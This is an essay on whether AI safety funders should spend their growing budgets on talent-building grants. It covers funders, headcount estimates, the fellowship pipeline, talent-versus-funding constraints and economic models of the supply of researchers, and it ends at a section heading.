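# Talent-building grants in AI safety when funding exceeds the supply of researchers

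## Who funds AI safety, and how people enter the field

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, somebody misuses it, or companies and governments handle it badly. A talent-building grant is meant mainly to increase the number or skill of people doing this work, rather than to fund their current research. It might pay for one person to study for six months or for an organisation to train a hundred people.

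Funders have made talent-building grants for years. How many to make has become a more pressing question in 2026, because the money that donors want to put into AI safety has grown very fast while organisations in the field complain that they cannot find the people they need. People in the field disagree about whether there is spare money to spend on training, and about which kinds of people are scarce.

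### The work and the employers

Technical research is the best-known part of the field. It includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities) and control (preventing a model from doing damage even if nobody fully trusts it). Governance work deals with laws, standards, corporate policy and international agreements. Operations staff handle hiring, contracts, payroll and events. Field-builders bring people in by running courses and fellowships or advising on careers.

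Companies, governments, universities and nonprofits all employ people to work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 75 people across technical and governance work, and the European AI Office had about 50. Of the 70 technical groups on McAleese's list, 55 have ten people or fewer, and many of those are a single professor's laboratory or a young nonprofit.

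Companies and governments pay their own safety staff, so grants mostly support the nonprofits, the academics and people working alone. The boundary leaks, though. When governments set up AI safety institutes they needed hundreds of people with technical governance experience, and according to 80,000 Hours, in *Grantmaking for AI safety*, many of the recruits had built that experience in fellowships and research programmes that grants had paid for. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity.)

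### How many people there are

McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, a unit that counts two half-time workers as one. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 did governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's 2022 count was 400. For the newer count, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

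Readers of the post pointed out that this method misses people. An academic in technical safety objected that it measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and so leaves out researchers who do the same work under another label. McAleese agreed. Coverage of Chinese research institutes is also thin. A few other errors inflate the count. One group appears twice on the technical list, and a member of a Cambridge centre listed at 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant questions.

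McAleese's company figures look especially low. In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted roughly 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. McAleese's entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic total 105, including governance staff, and adding xAI's team of two or three would make little difference. Six months of hiring explains some of the gap, and differing definitions probably explain some too, since Olson's tally has no fixed test of what counts as safety work. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's would still raise the total for the field to nearly 1,400 without adding any academics.

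Someone else also estimated 1,400, by extending McAleese's growth curve to spring 2026. A grantmaker at the field's largest funder replied that this too was likely an underestimate, so the true number is probably well above 1,400, but no one knows how far above.

### The funders

That largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set it up, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the name change came with an offer of free advice to other large donors. Coefficient also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, but it is by far the largest grantmaker in AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that it supplied well over half of all philanthropic funding for the field through 2024.

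Several smaller funders matter because they work differently:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mainly the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, takes on temporary grantmakers. People who have been around the field for a while spend a month or two looking into applicants and then direct millions of dollars.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes comparatively small grants, a lot of them to individuals.
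- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf.

Newer funders include the Astralis Foundation, the Navigation Fund, Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences, the donation platform Manifund, and two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research agency ARIA. A reader listed these in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) while trying to count the world's AI safety grantmakers. The OpenAI Foundation could outgrow all of them, since it controls hundreds of billions of dollars and has made "AI resilience" one of its main areas.

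AI companies contribute mainly by employing their own safety researchers. They sometimes fund outside groups too, as when Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

### How much money

All donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025, Coefficient alone gave over $400 million. Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in May 2026 that Coefficient expected to grant "in the neighborhood of $1 billion" for AI that year from Good Ventures' money, plus more from dozens of other donors it advises. By August, 80,000 Hours was putting the planned amount at over $1 billion.

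Funding for technical safety has also grown. Coefficient's technical safety team gave $40 million in 2024 and was on track to give more than $130 million in 2025, according to its job advertisement, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* (2025). MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* later put the 2025 total at over $150 million, nearly four times the 2024 amount.

80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had spent under $5 billion in total on AI safety by the middle of 2026. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the writer of the estimate used to work at Coefficient. The writer therefore has good access to Coefficient's numbers but a weaker view of other funders' numbers.

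These sums are large relative to the field's headcount. One funder's budget of a billion dollars for one year, divided among 1,400 people, is about $700,000 each, and many of them draw company or government salaries and need no grant. The comparison is crude, since grants also buy computing power and pay for people the field has not yet hired. But even if the real headcount were double, the budget would still come to about $350,000 each.

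Much more money may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, what American philanthropy would look like if that happened. Berger started from an estimate of about $370 billion in new charitable wealth, taken from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. If donors spent a tenth of that wealth each year, he reckoned, they would give away "in the ballpark of $40-ish billion" annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers all charitable causes, not just AI safety, and Berger said Coefficient had basically no idea how much of it would pass through the organisation.

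Anthropic has since listed. It priced its shares on 18 November 2026 and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Nicole Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, went through the charitable promises attached to it:

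| Who gives | What they have promised | Approximate value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Shares pledged by about half the staff | $23 billion | Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days |
| Anthropic, matching its employees | One or three shares for each share pledged | $53 billion at $95 a share | Follows the employees' gifts |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
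| The seven co-founders | 80% of their personal equity | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | Lockup of up to 365 days, with some shares released earlier |

The founders' pledge is not legally binding, and every value in the table moves with the share price. No one has reserved this money for AI safety. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of whom cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), so very little of the money can have reached a safety organisation yet. Funders take the prospect seriously because even a small share of it would be large compared with current AI safety budgets. 80,000 Hours argues that hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI care about AI safety, so some fraction of their giving will probably go there. Five percent of Berger's $40 billion would be $2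 billion a year, about double Coefficient's AI budget for 2026. Coefficient's staff report that they already have too few grantmakers to distribute their current funds.

### From course to job

A customary route into AI safety has developed over the past several years, though the field has no licensing exam and few degree programmes. People usually start with a course, mostly online, that involves some weeks of reading and group discussion. The training organisation BlueDot Impact runs courses of this kind. People heading for technical work may then attend a bootcamp such as ARENA, which offers several weeks of intensive practice in the programming that safety research requires. Part-time schemes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp give people a first research project under someone more experienced.

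The next step is a fellowship, a selective programme of weeks or months that pays participants to do supervised research or policy work. MATS, the best-known technical fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). ERA, Talos, IAPS and GovAI offer governance fellowships. Fellows then look for jobs at companies, institutes or nonprofits, start a doctorate, or found a new organisation.

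*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, provides some evidence of the route. It found that 13 people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. GovAI had the same numbers of links with ERA, IAPS and Talos. These are the strongest connections in the data, but they involve only a small share of the alumni, which suggests that plenty of entrants skip steps or arrive from elsewhere.

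Some researchers do more than one fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists one who had a doctorate in AI alignment from King's College London and had completed two technical fellowships, LASR and MATS, before starting at ERA. The number of fellowship places in a year is therefore higher than the number of newcomers, and the size of the gap depends on how common such careers are.

### The grants that pay for it

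Talent-building grants can go to programmes or to individuals, and those for individuals are of two kinds. An *upskilling grant* lets someone study or practise full-time for some months before taking up safety work. For example, a recent graduate might use one to learn interpretability by reproducing published experiments. A *career-transition grant* covers living costs while someone, such as a software engineer or a civil servant, moves into safety work from another occupation. The two overlap because people changing careers generally have to study as well. The Long-Term Future Fund has been a regular source of both. 80,000 Hours observes that a few million dollars can fund dozens of people for several years, which implies roughly $50,000 to $100,000 per person per year.

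Programme grants pay organisations to run courses, bootcamps and fellowships, and the participants receive teaching, a stipend or both. 80,000 Hours says such grants made the field's growth possible, and gives MATS and BlueDot as examples. Funders sometimes suggest programmes themselves. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, thought the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was well placed to teach practical policy skills, and suggested that it add a fellowship to its research. The institute had already considered this, and Hazell's advice and a Coefficient grant convinced it to go ahead.

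Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London. According to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (2026), it pays each fellow £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, and covers travel, weekday meals and computing power, with £2,000 towards housing for those who live outside London. Fellows meet an outside mentor and a Pivotal research manager every week. Funders often pay for more than the initial nine weeks, because strong projects can win up to six more months of funding, and about 90% of applications for an extension succeeded in the most recent cohort.

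In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. Junior staff there will no doubt learn a great deal, but the grant is mainly for research rather than training. By contrast, basic stipends for a Pivotal cohort of about 25 total about £150,000, though salaries, mentors' time, office space and extensions make the real cost per fellow much higher. If that cost is ten times the stipend, $100 million (a tenth of Coefficient's planned AI grants for 2026) would put more than a thousand people through such a programme, roughly as many as McAleese counted in the whole field.

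## What it means to be short of talent rather than money

Putting another thousand people through fellowships is worthwhile only if the field needs more of the kind of people that fellowships produce. Funders and careers advisers usually discuss this by asking whether a field is *talent-constrained* or *funding-constrained*. Both terms are about marginal value, which is what the next person or dollar adds, rather than the average value of the people and money already there.

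A field is funding-constrained when an extra dollar would bring in people or effort worth more than a dollar. It is talent-constrained when one more suitable person would add more value than the money needed to employ them. A field can be both at once. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two hypothetical organisations with ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million, barely enough for its current costs, and has heard from several good candidates it cannot afford to hire. A donor would do more good by giving to B, and a suitable jobseeker would do more good by joining A.

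80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) uses a slightly different test, in which a cause lacks a given type of talent when one more paid worker of that type would advance it much more than a donation the size of the worker's salary. The test compares people with money within one cause, so a donor can't use it to judge whether either would be better used in another cause. People also soon forgot that it applies to only one type of talent at a time.

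### A simple model

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a 2021 talk by Benjamin Todd, treats a movement's impact as depending on how many people and how much funding it has. For AI safety it helps to divide the people up. Suppose a year's research output, Y, depends on money (M), researchers (R), people able to supervise them (S) and grantmakers (G):

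Y = A × Mᵃ × Rᵇ × Sᶜ × Gᵈ

A stands for everything else, such as the quality of the field's ideas. Each exponent is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. One more researcher then adds bY/R, while money equal to a researcher's salary, w, adds waY/M. The ratio between them is

(b/a) × M/(wR)

If the result is well above 1, the field is short of researchers by 80,000 Hours' test. The same calculation works for supervisors and grantmakers. When the exponents are equal, the result is the field's budget divided by what the field pays that group.

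Here is an imaginary field with a budget of $1 billion and all four exponents set to a quarter:

| Group | Number | Salary | Total pay | Value of one more person, in multiples of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | $200,000 | $200 million | 5 |
| Supervisors | 100 | $400,000 | $40 million | 25 |
| Grantmakers | 50 | $200,000 | $10 million | 100 |

AI safety is short of researchers, supervisors and grantmakers. It may be short of money too, if a dollar still does more good there than elsewhere. Under the formula, doubling the number of researchers alone raises output by only 19%, while doubling all three groups raises it by 68%. Even the 19% is probably too high, because the formula ignores the supervisors' time that newcomers take up.

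Nobody has measured the real exponents. If grantmakers mattered a tenth as much as they do in the table, one more would be worth 10 salaries instead of 100. So the model can't be used to rank the shortages in AI safety, but it does show that whether the field is short of talent has a separate answer for each kind of person.

### Measuring a shortage

The number of posts that employers can't fill is an obvious but imperfect measure of a talent shortage, because employers may be offering too little pay. Kellogg Insight's *When You're Stuck on "Help Wanted"* describes research on firms that are unsure of the going wage. These firms start with a low offer to avoid overpaying and raise it slowly, so posts stay open that a better offer would have filled. Vacancy counts also miss jobs that an organisation would create if it had someone to manage them.

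80,000 Hours tried to measure the value of hires more directly by surveying leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with money and careers. Many AI safety funders and staff entered the field through this movement. For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours asked the leaders how much money would have compensated them if a typical recent hire had been unavailable to everyone for three years. It repeated the exercise with slightly different wording for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). About two dozen people answered each time.

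| | 2017 median | 2018 median | 2018, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

The 2018 survey also asked how much Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) should pay to add one person who could get a job in technical AI safety research. The median answer was $2.5 million.

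These well-known numbers are much less useful than they look. They concern people whom the organisation had already found, checked and trained. Doing the same for the next hire takes up senior staff's time, and the hire may not work out. Also, a leader with no good use for another million dollars will happily forgo it, so a high answer may mean only that the organisation doesn't need money. The answers were hasty too. In 2017 many respondents gave 1/x instead of x on one of the harder questions, and a single outlier raised the average value of a senior hire from $3.6 million to $7.6 million. 80,000 Hours eventually advised readers not to change their minds very much because of the figures.

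A simpler question from 2017 avoids the hindsight problem, though the answers are still guesses. Leaders thought that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let them do 49% more (averages weighted by the size of the organisation). In the formula above, these correspond roughly to exponents of about 0.36 for money and 0.58 for people.

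Pay is a third possible measure, since employers should have to pay more for a scarce skill. But nonprofit pay follows convention. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market*, a 2019 essay, cites an analysis of more than 27,000 American nonprofits, in which chief executives' pay depended strongly on what similar-sized organisations paid and only modestly on performance. AI safety seems to have a similar problem. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, reports that technical jobs typically pay better than field-building jobs, yet employers struggle badly to find field-builders. The lower pay might mean that field-building skills are common, or it might be why employers have such trouble hiring people who have them.

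### Why not just pay more?

To an economist, a shortage exists only at a given wage. If an organisation can't hire anyone good at $90,000, good people cost more than that. Vipul Naik's 2014 post *On the concept of talent constrained organizations* asked why organisations that would turn down large sums to get a star didn't offer the star those sums. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* includes the objection in its definition: an organisation is talent-constrained only if it can't reasonably easily get the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". On this view, a lack of money often causes the lack of talent.

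Low pay is a weak test of commitment because it probably screens out people with children and mortgages at least as well as it screens out the uncommitted. Some employers nevertheless argue that it selects for commitment, and one respondent to the 2017 survey thought higher salaries would do little because "the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones". But the 2019 essay quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had found that some people need substantially more pay than others even when they believe strongly in the mission.

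The better reply to the economist's objection is that training researchers takes time. 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that raising salaries in AI safety wouldn't help much, because few people were interested in the work and the skills took many years to acquire. The then chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, made a similar point to Naik, saying that the world trains programmers and financiers but nobody was training people for MIRI's kind of research. Higher pay can attract experienced people from other employers immediately, but it can't produce more of them within a year. Over a decade it would, as students noticed the pay and prepared for the work, so the objection is stronger over longer periods.

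Employers may also fail to recognise the people they need. The MIRI chief executive pointed out that Nate Soares, a recent and clearly valuable hire, had no research publications and had learned the relevant logic only a few months earlier. The chief executive thought there were probably other good hires, but said "I just don't know what they look like". Advertising a very high salary doesn't solve this problem and may attract more people who are good at seeming talented.

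In 2017, roughly a third of those who suggested how to spend more on recruitment worried that paying a newcomer a higher salary would force them to raise everyone's. Suppose an organisation pays 20 people $100,000 each and the right candidate wants $150,000. If it has to match that for everyone, the hire costs $1.15 million a year, so a leader could sincerely value the candidate at $1 million and still be right not to make the offer.

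These explanations call for different remedies. Training can shorten the years it takes to acquire a skill, and a fellowship gives an employer some evidence of what an unknown person can do. Neither addresses low pay. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that low pay hurts senior hiring most, because experienced people may give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year by changing jobs and are more likely to have dependants. If so, training grants can't fix part of the shortage of senior people, and higher salaries would compete with training for the same money.

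### How the claim has changed since 2015

The 2015 essay was largely a response to *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. 80,000 Hours thought too many people were doing this and too few were learning to do the work themselves. Its evidence on AI safety came mostly from funders. Two academic centres had raised large grants but might not find enough talented researchers to fill the posts. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy judged that another $1 million would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Some other wealthy donors wanted to fund researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones. This was reasonable evidence in 2015, when the field was tiny and few people had heard of it.

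The surveys then seemed to confirm that the whole movement was short of talent rather than money. In 2018, organisations rated how much a lack of talent constrained them at 2.8 out of 4, and a lack of funding at 1.5. Many readers took this to mean that organisations would hire almost any able person who applied.

In early 2019 a pseudonymous applicant gave evidence against that. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* reports 20 applications, which took seven or eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. The writer had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students, had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying, and knew several other people with similar records and no offers. Another applicant, who had spent at least 220 hours on changing careers, replied with more mixed results, including a place at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. These are personal stories,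 and few of the jobs were in AI safety research. But the case for a general shortage rested on employers' impressions, and detailed accounts from applicants were enough to weaken it. *The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a "very misleading phrase" that had left talented recent graduates jobless and disillusioned.

80,000 Hours had already begun to back away from the term in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, where it accepted part of the blame for the confusion and recommended naming the specific skills that a problem needed. A field could be short of people who could run a research group even while many graduates wanted to join one.

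In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, which had 7,400 active members. Committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of members had recently grown by 10–20%. Todd illustrated the surplus with partly invented round numbers. If donors could spend 2% of $50 billion each year forever, they would have $1 billion a year. Employing 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million unspent. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million.

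Todd said that the field was short of people who could think of large projects, run them, or judge them for funders. Junior posts were limited because there were too few leaders to create them. Todd counted about 40 supporting jobs advertised over two months, or perhaps 240 a year, while around 1,000 people early in their careers were looking for that kind of work.

More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd had warned that a market crash could easily wipe out 80% of its value. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and prosecutors charged its leaders with fraud. Discussion shifted from how to spend a surplus to how to find new donors. *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* drew attention to the danger of relying on a single funder, and 80,000 Hours added FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried to its advice on earning to give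 as a negative example.

The supply of skilled people had not changed. Even without FTX, Todd's formula would still have given a surplus, since 2% of $30 billion is $600 million, well above the $225 million wage bill. But money that a billionaire has committed and not yet given doesn't help a project that has just lost its grant. In 2021 Todd put actual giving at about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the committed total, and most of that came from Open Philanthropy. Whether a project was short of money depended on how fast one funder chose to spend. The same caution applies to the Anthropic pledges of 2026, which are also large, revocable and concentrated in one company's shares.

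Opinion swung back in 2025 and 2026 as Coefficient's AI budget grew and Anthropic prepared to go public. This time the evidence came largely from grantmakers, who reported leaving promising opportunities unfunded because they had no time to look into them. These reports are evidence of a shortage of grantmakers, rather than the general talent shortage that people often take them to prove. They also suggest that some capable people can't get money despite the surplus.

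### Who was scarce in 2026

Zurek's review is the fullest attempt to work out which people the field lacks. In late April 2026, Zurek gathered all available posts and documents from roughly the previous three years, and added conversations with people in the field and five interviews with senior operations professionals. Zurek had worked in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on a few prolific sources, especially Coefficient's grantmakers and MATS. Those sources know a great deal, but their jobs shape how they see the field.

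**Researchers.** Fellowships already produce plenty of junior researchers. Employers lack senior people who can work independently and supervise others. Research managers are particularly hard to find, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. MATS Research reached much the same view after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and also concluded that AI automation was raising the standard for human recruits. The review's findings on researchers are its best supported, though nobody has estimated how many senior researchers are missing, and it is often unclear whether "research" in the underlying posts includes policy research. Zurek still thinks new training programmes would be valuable if they drew on more senior people or prepared participants for jobs that employers can't fill.

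**Governance.** Zurek was least sure about this group. The most comprehensive public account of what governance employers wanted, from 2023, reported demand for researchers who could develop a valuable research agenda and, at some AI companies, for people to help put policies into practice. Newer, unpublished data suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The pool is smaller still because jobs tend to be in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A general course in AI policy won't relieve a shortage caused by citizenship rules.

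**Security.** The field also seems to need people who can protect AI systems and their underlying code from theft and attack. Respondents to a 2023 survey often said information security experts were particularly needed, and a later analysis found that nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required such skills. Very few programmes train people for this, which is a reason to start new ones. However, job advertisements show which skills employers want but not how long they search for them, and AI companies can afford to train security staff themselves. Zurek also didn't know how hacking by AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos would change the work, so a skill that is scarce now may be less scarce by the time a trainee has learned it.

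**Operations and field-building.** Organisations can often recruit accountants and lawyers from outside the field. They have more trouble finding programme managers and others who need to understand AI safety, and the most trouble finding heads of operations and chiefs of staff. Candidates tend to be either committed but junior, or experienced but uninterested in the mission. An empty senior operations post can stop an organisation from growing, so filling one may allow it to take on several researchers. The evidence is mostly anecdote and unpublished data, including Zurek's five interviews. One reader disputed Zurek's claim that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the community, arguing that environmental, labour and civil rights movements have done this work for decades. If so, recruiting more widely might help more than training beginners.

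**Grantmakers.** Zurek quotes an estimate by Julian Hazell, by then at the Astralis Foundation, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year and Coefficient's technical team tripled over the same period, but Zurek suspects that growing any faster would lower quality. People disagree about how much experience the job needs. 80,000 Hours presents grantmaking as something to move into after working in a field, but Hazell joined Coefficient straight from graduate school. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient, says even junior recruits can help develop its technical strategy. Nearly all the evidence comes from Coefficient, and Zurek found little recent information about hiring at other foundations.

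Zurek suspects that AI safety has too few founders and leaders but found no solid evidence. Respondents to a 2024 survey expected leadership and strategy skills to be the most valuable to recruit for across effective altruism, though this may not be true of AI safety. No incubator that Zurek knew of had reported a lack of promising founders. Zurek guesses that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. Missing leaders are hard to count because a researcher may take over out of duty when a director leaves, and the post then looks filled from outside.

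## The case for spending surplus money on training

A field with more money than people might reasonably spend the surplus on training more people, and Coefficient already does so on a large scale. Asya, who works on Coefficient's capacity-building team, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya thinks such work is still "massively underrated".

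The usual argument is about multiplication. Someone who does safety work and also persuades an equally talented friend to do it for life has almost doubled their own impact, provided the persuading took little time. Courses and fellowships would do the same thing in bulk. Asya acknowledges that this depends on how good the direct work would have been and on how easy it is to win over people of similar ability. A funder with a surplus needs a few more premises than that:

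1. Funders have more money than existing people can use on good projects.
2. Grants can increase the number of capable people.
3. Those people will find useful work.
4. Their work will be good enough.
5. It will come in time.
6. No other use of the money does more.

The cost of an extra year of research depends on how far premises 2 to 5 hold, and whether a funder should pay it depends on premises 1 and 6.

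### Is there money to spare?

Coefficient's own AI budget is only part of the money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, some of the other funders it advises have billions to give. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all causes.

There is no real surplus if good teams already in the field lack money they could use well, and some of them may. If Coefficient doubled its number of grantmakers and they soon found enough good projects by experienced people to use up the budget, the apparent surplus would turn out to be a backlog of unfunded projects, and the money should go to those instead. Training still has an advantage while grantmakers are scarce, because a single grant to a fellowship can pay for a hundred people and so takes less of a grantmaker's time per dollar.

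A stock market crash could also mean there is no surplus to spend. Stan (2026) tied the next wave of money to two AI companies' stock market listings in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Anthropic has since gone public, but the money still depends on the share price. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on Chen's draft got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, in which case a crash would make all the main funders poorer at once.

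A crash would be worse for training than for most grants, because a funder who trains 500 people in 2027 is counting on somebody to pay their salaries in 2029. Another commenter thought a crash might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less then. That seems right if the crash came from AI progress stalling, but not if investors just lost confidence.

### Can grants produce more capable people?

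In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient's capacity-building team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups came first at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Only 2% named MATS, which was still young, so the survey is better evidence about early encounters with the subject than about fellowships.

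The survey probably makes the programmes look better than they are, because it covers people who stayed in the field or looked likely to, and leaves out those who attended the same groups and then did something else. A programme can also be an important influence on someone without changing where they end up. One grantmaker whom Asya quotes had received a career development grant and a GovAI fellowship, but thinks they "probably would've eventually" gone into AI governance work anyway. The help made this person useful much sooner, but that may amount to a year or two of extra work rather than a whole career.

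The premise would be false if people who narrowly missed a grant or fellowship entered the field as often as people who got one, or if extra spending mostly raised the pay of people already in the field. Economists have studied the second possibility in science for decades.

#### Spending more and getting the same scientists

Spending on researchers, E, is the number of researchers, N, times their average pay, w:

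E = N × w

So spending can rise without any increase in research, if pay rises instead. Which of them rises depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is e, a small increase in spending divides like this:

- e/(1 + e) of it goes on more researchers
- 1/(1 + e) of it goes on higher pay

If the elasticity of the supply of researchers is zero, existing researchers get all the extra money. They get half if the elasticity is 1 and a fifth if it is 4.

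Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect by comparing American scientists' and engineers' pay, as recorded in a government household survey, with changes in federal research spending from 1968 to 1994. Between 1980 and 1984, a military build-up raised that spending by 11% as a share of GDP. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this increased physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Postrel, in *Rerouting the pork barrel*, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it less likely that all engineers' pay was rising for some other reason.

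If total spending on physicists had also risen by 11%, the formula above would give an elasticity of about 0.8, and more than half of the increase would have gone to higher pay. This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether spending rose that much. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of the effect of research funding may be 30% to 50% too high. Private companies also had to pay their scientists more, so some private research probably didn't happen.

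The supply of scientists seems to respond much better over longer periods, since it takes years to train them. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies. They found that increases in non-defence budgets led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with returns of 140% to 210%. In a summary of the work, *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy points out that increases also tended to come before rises in the number of new PhDs and researchers.

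Goolsbee's result applies only partly to AI safety. A country that wants more physicists has to train them or bring them in from abroad, whereas AI safety is a tiny field that can recruit from a very large machine-learning workforce. It could double in size with little effect on machine-learning employers, so the supply of people with general technical skills should be quite elastic. But the supply of people who have already led safety research is almost fixed for the next year or two. If several nonprofits use new grants to compete for the same fifty research leads, most of the money will go to higher pay, much as it did for physicists.

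#### Romer's case for paying for supply

If extra demand for scientists mostly raises their pay, a government could subsidise the supply instead. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the United States had made the mistake of subsidising only demand. Tax credits and research grants helped firms hire scientists, but nobody had checked whether universities would train more of them.

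Romer, an economist then at Stanford, thought that higher pay wouldn't bring more students into science. Students had little idea what scientists earned. His research assistant wrote to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none sent the distribution of its graduates' salaries. Seven out of ten business schools put salary information in their application packs. Universities also had reasons to keep science classes small, and they graded science students harder. In a sample of 21 selective universities, 54% of students in certain mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in comparable English courses. The number of engineering degrees was the same in 1995 as in 1981, despite the boom in computing.

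Romer proposed that the government pay universities about $1 billion a year for 100,000 additional science and engineering degrees, or $10,000 each. It would also offer graduate fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years, which students could take to any programme they liked. Romer suggested choosing the recipients at random from promising school-leavers, which would have shown how many of them the money drew into science. These were proposals, so there are no results to report, but AI safety funders could also reward only extra graduates and build a comparison group into their fellowships.

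A research grant that lets an AI safety organisation hire subsidises the demand for researchers, while a talent-building grant subsidises the supply. Romer's diagnosis fits the field rather well, because few universities teach the subject and most students know little about careers in it. But the argument for subsidising supply is weaker when employers can recruit from outside, as Romer's figures illustrate. Between 1986 and 1995, American universities increased the number of science and engineering doctorates they awarded from about 12,500 to 19,000 a year. Doctorates for US citizens rose by roughly a quarter, from 8,000 to 10,000, while doctorates for foreigners doubled, from 4,500 to 9,000. AI safety could recruit machine-learning engineers in a similar way. If they came for a decent salary and learned on the job, funders could expand the field by paying for jobs, without paying for much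 training.

#### The price of changing topic

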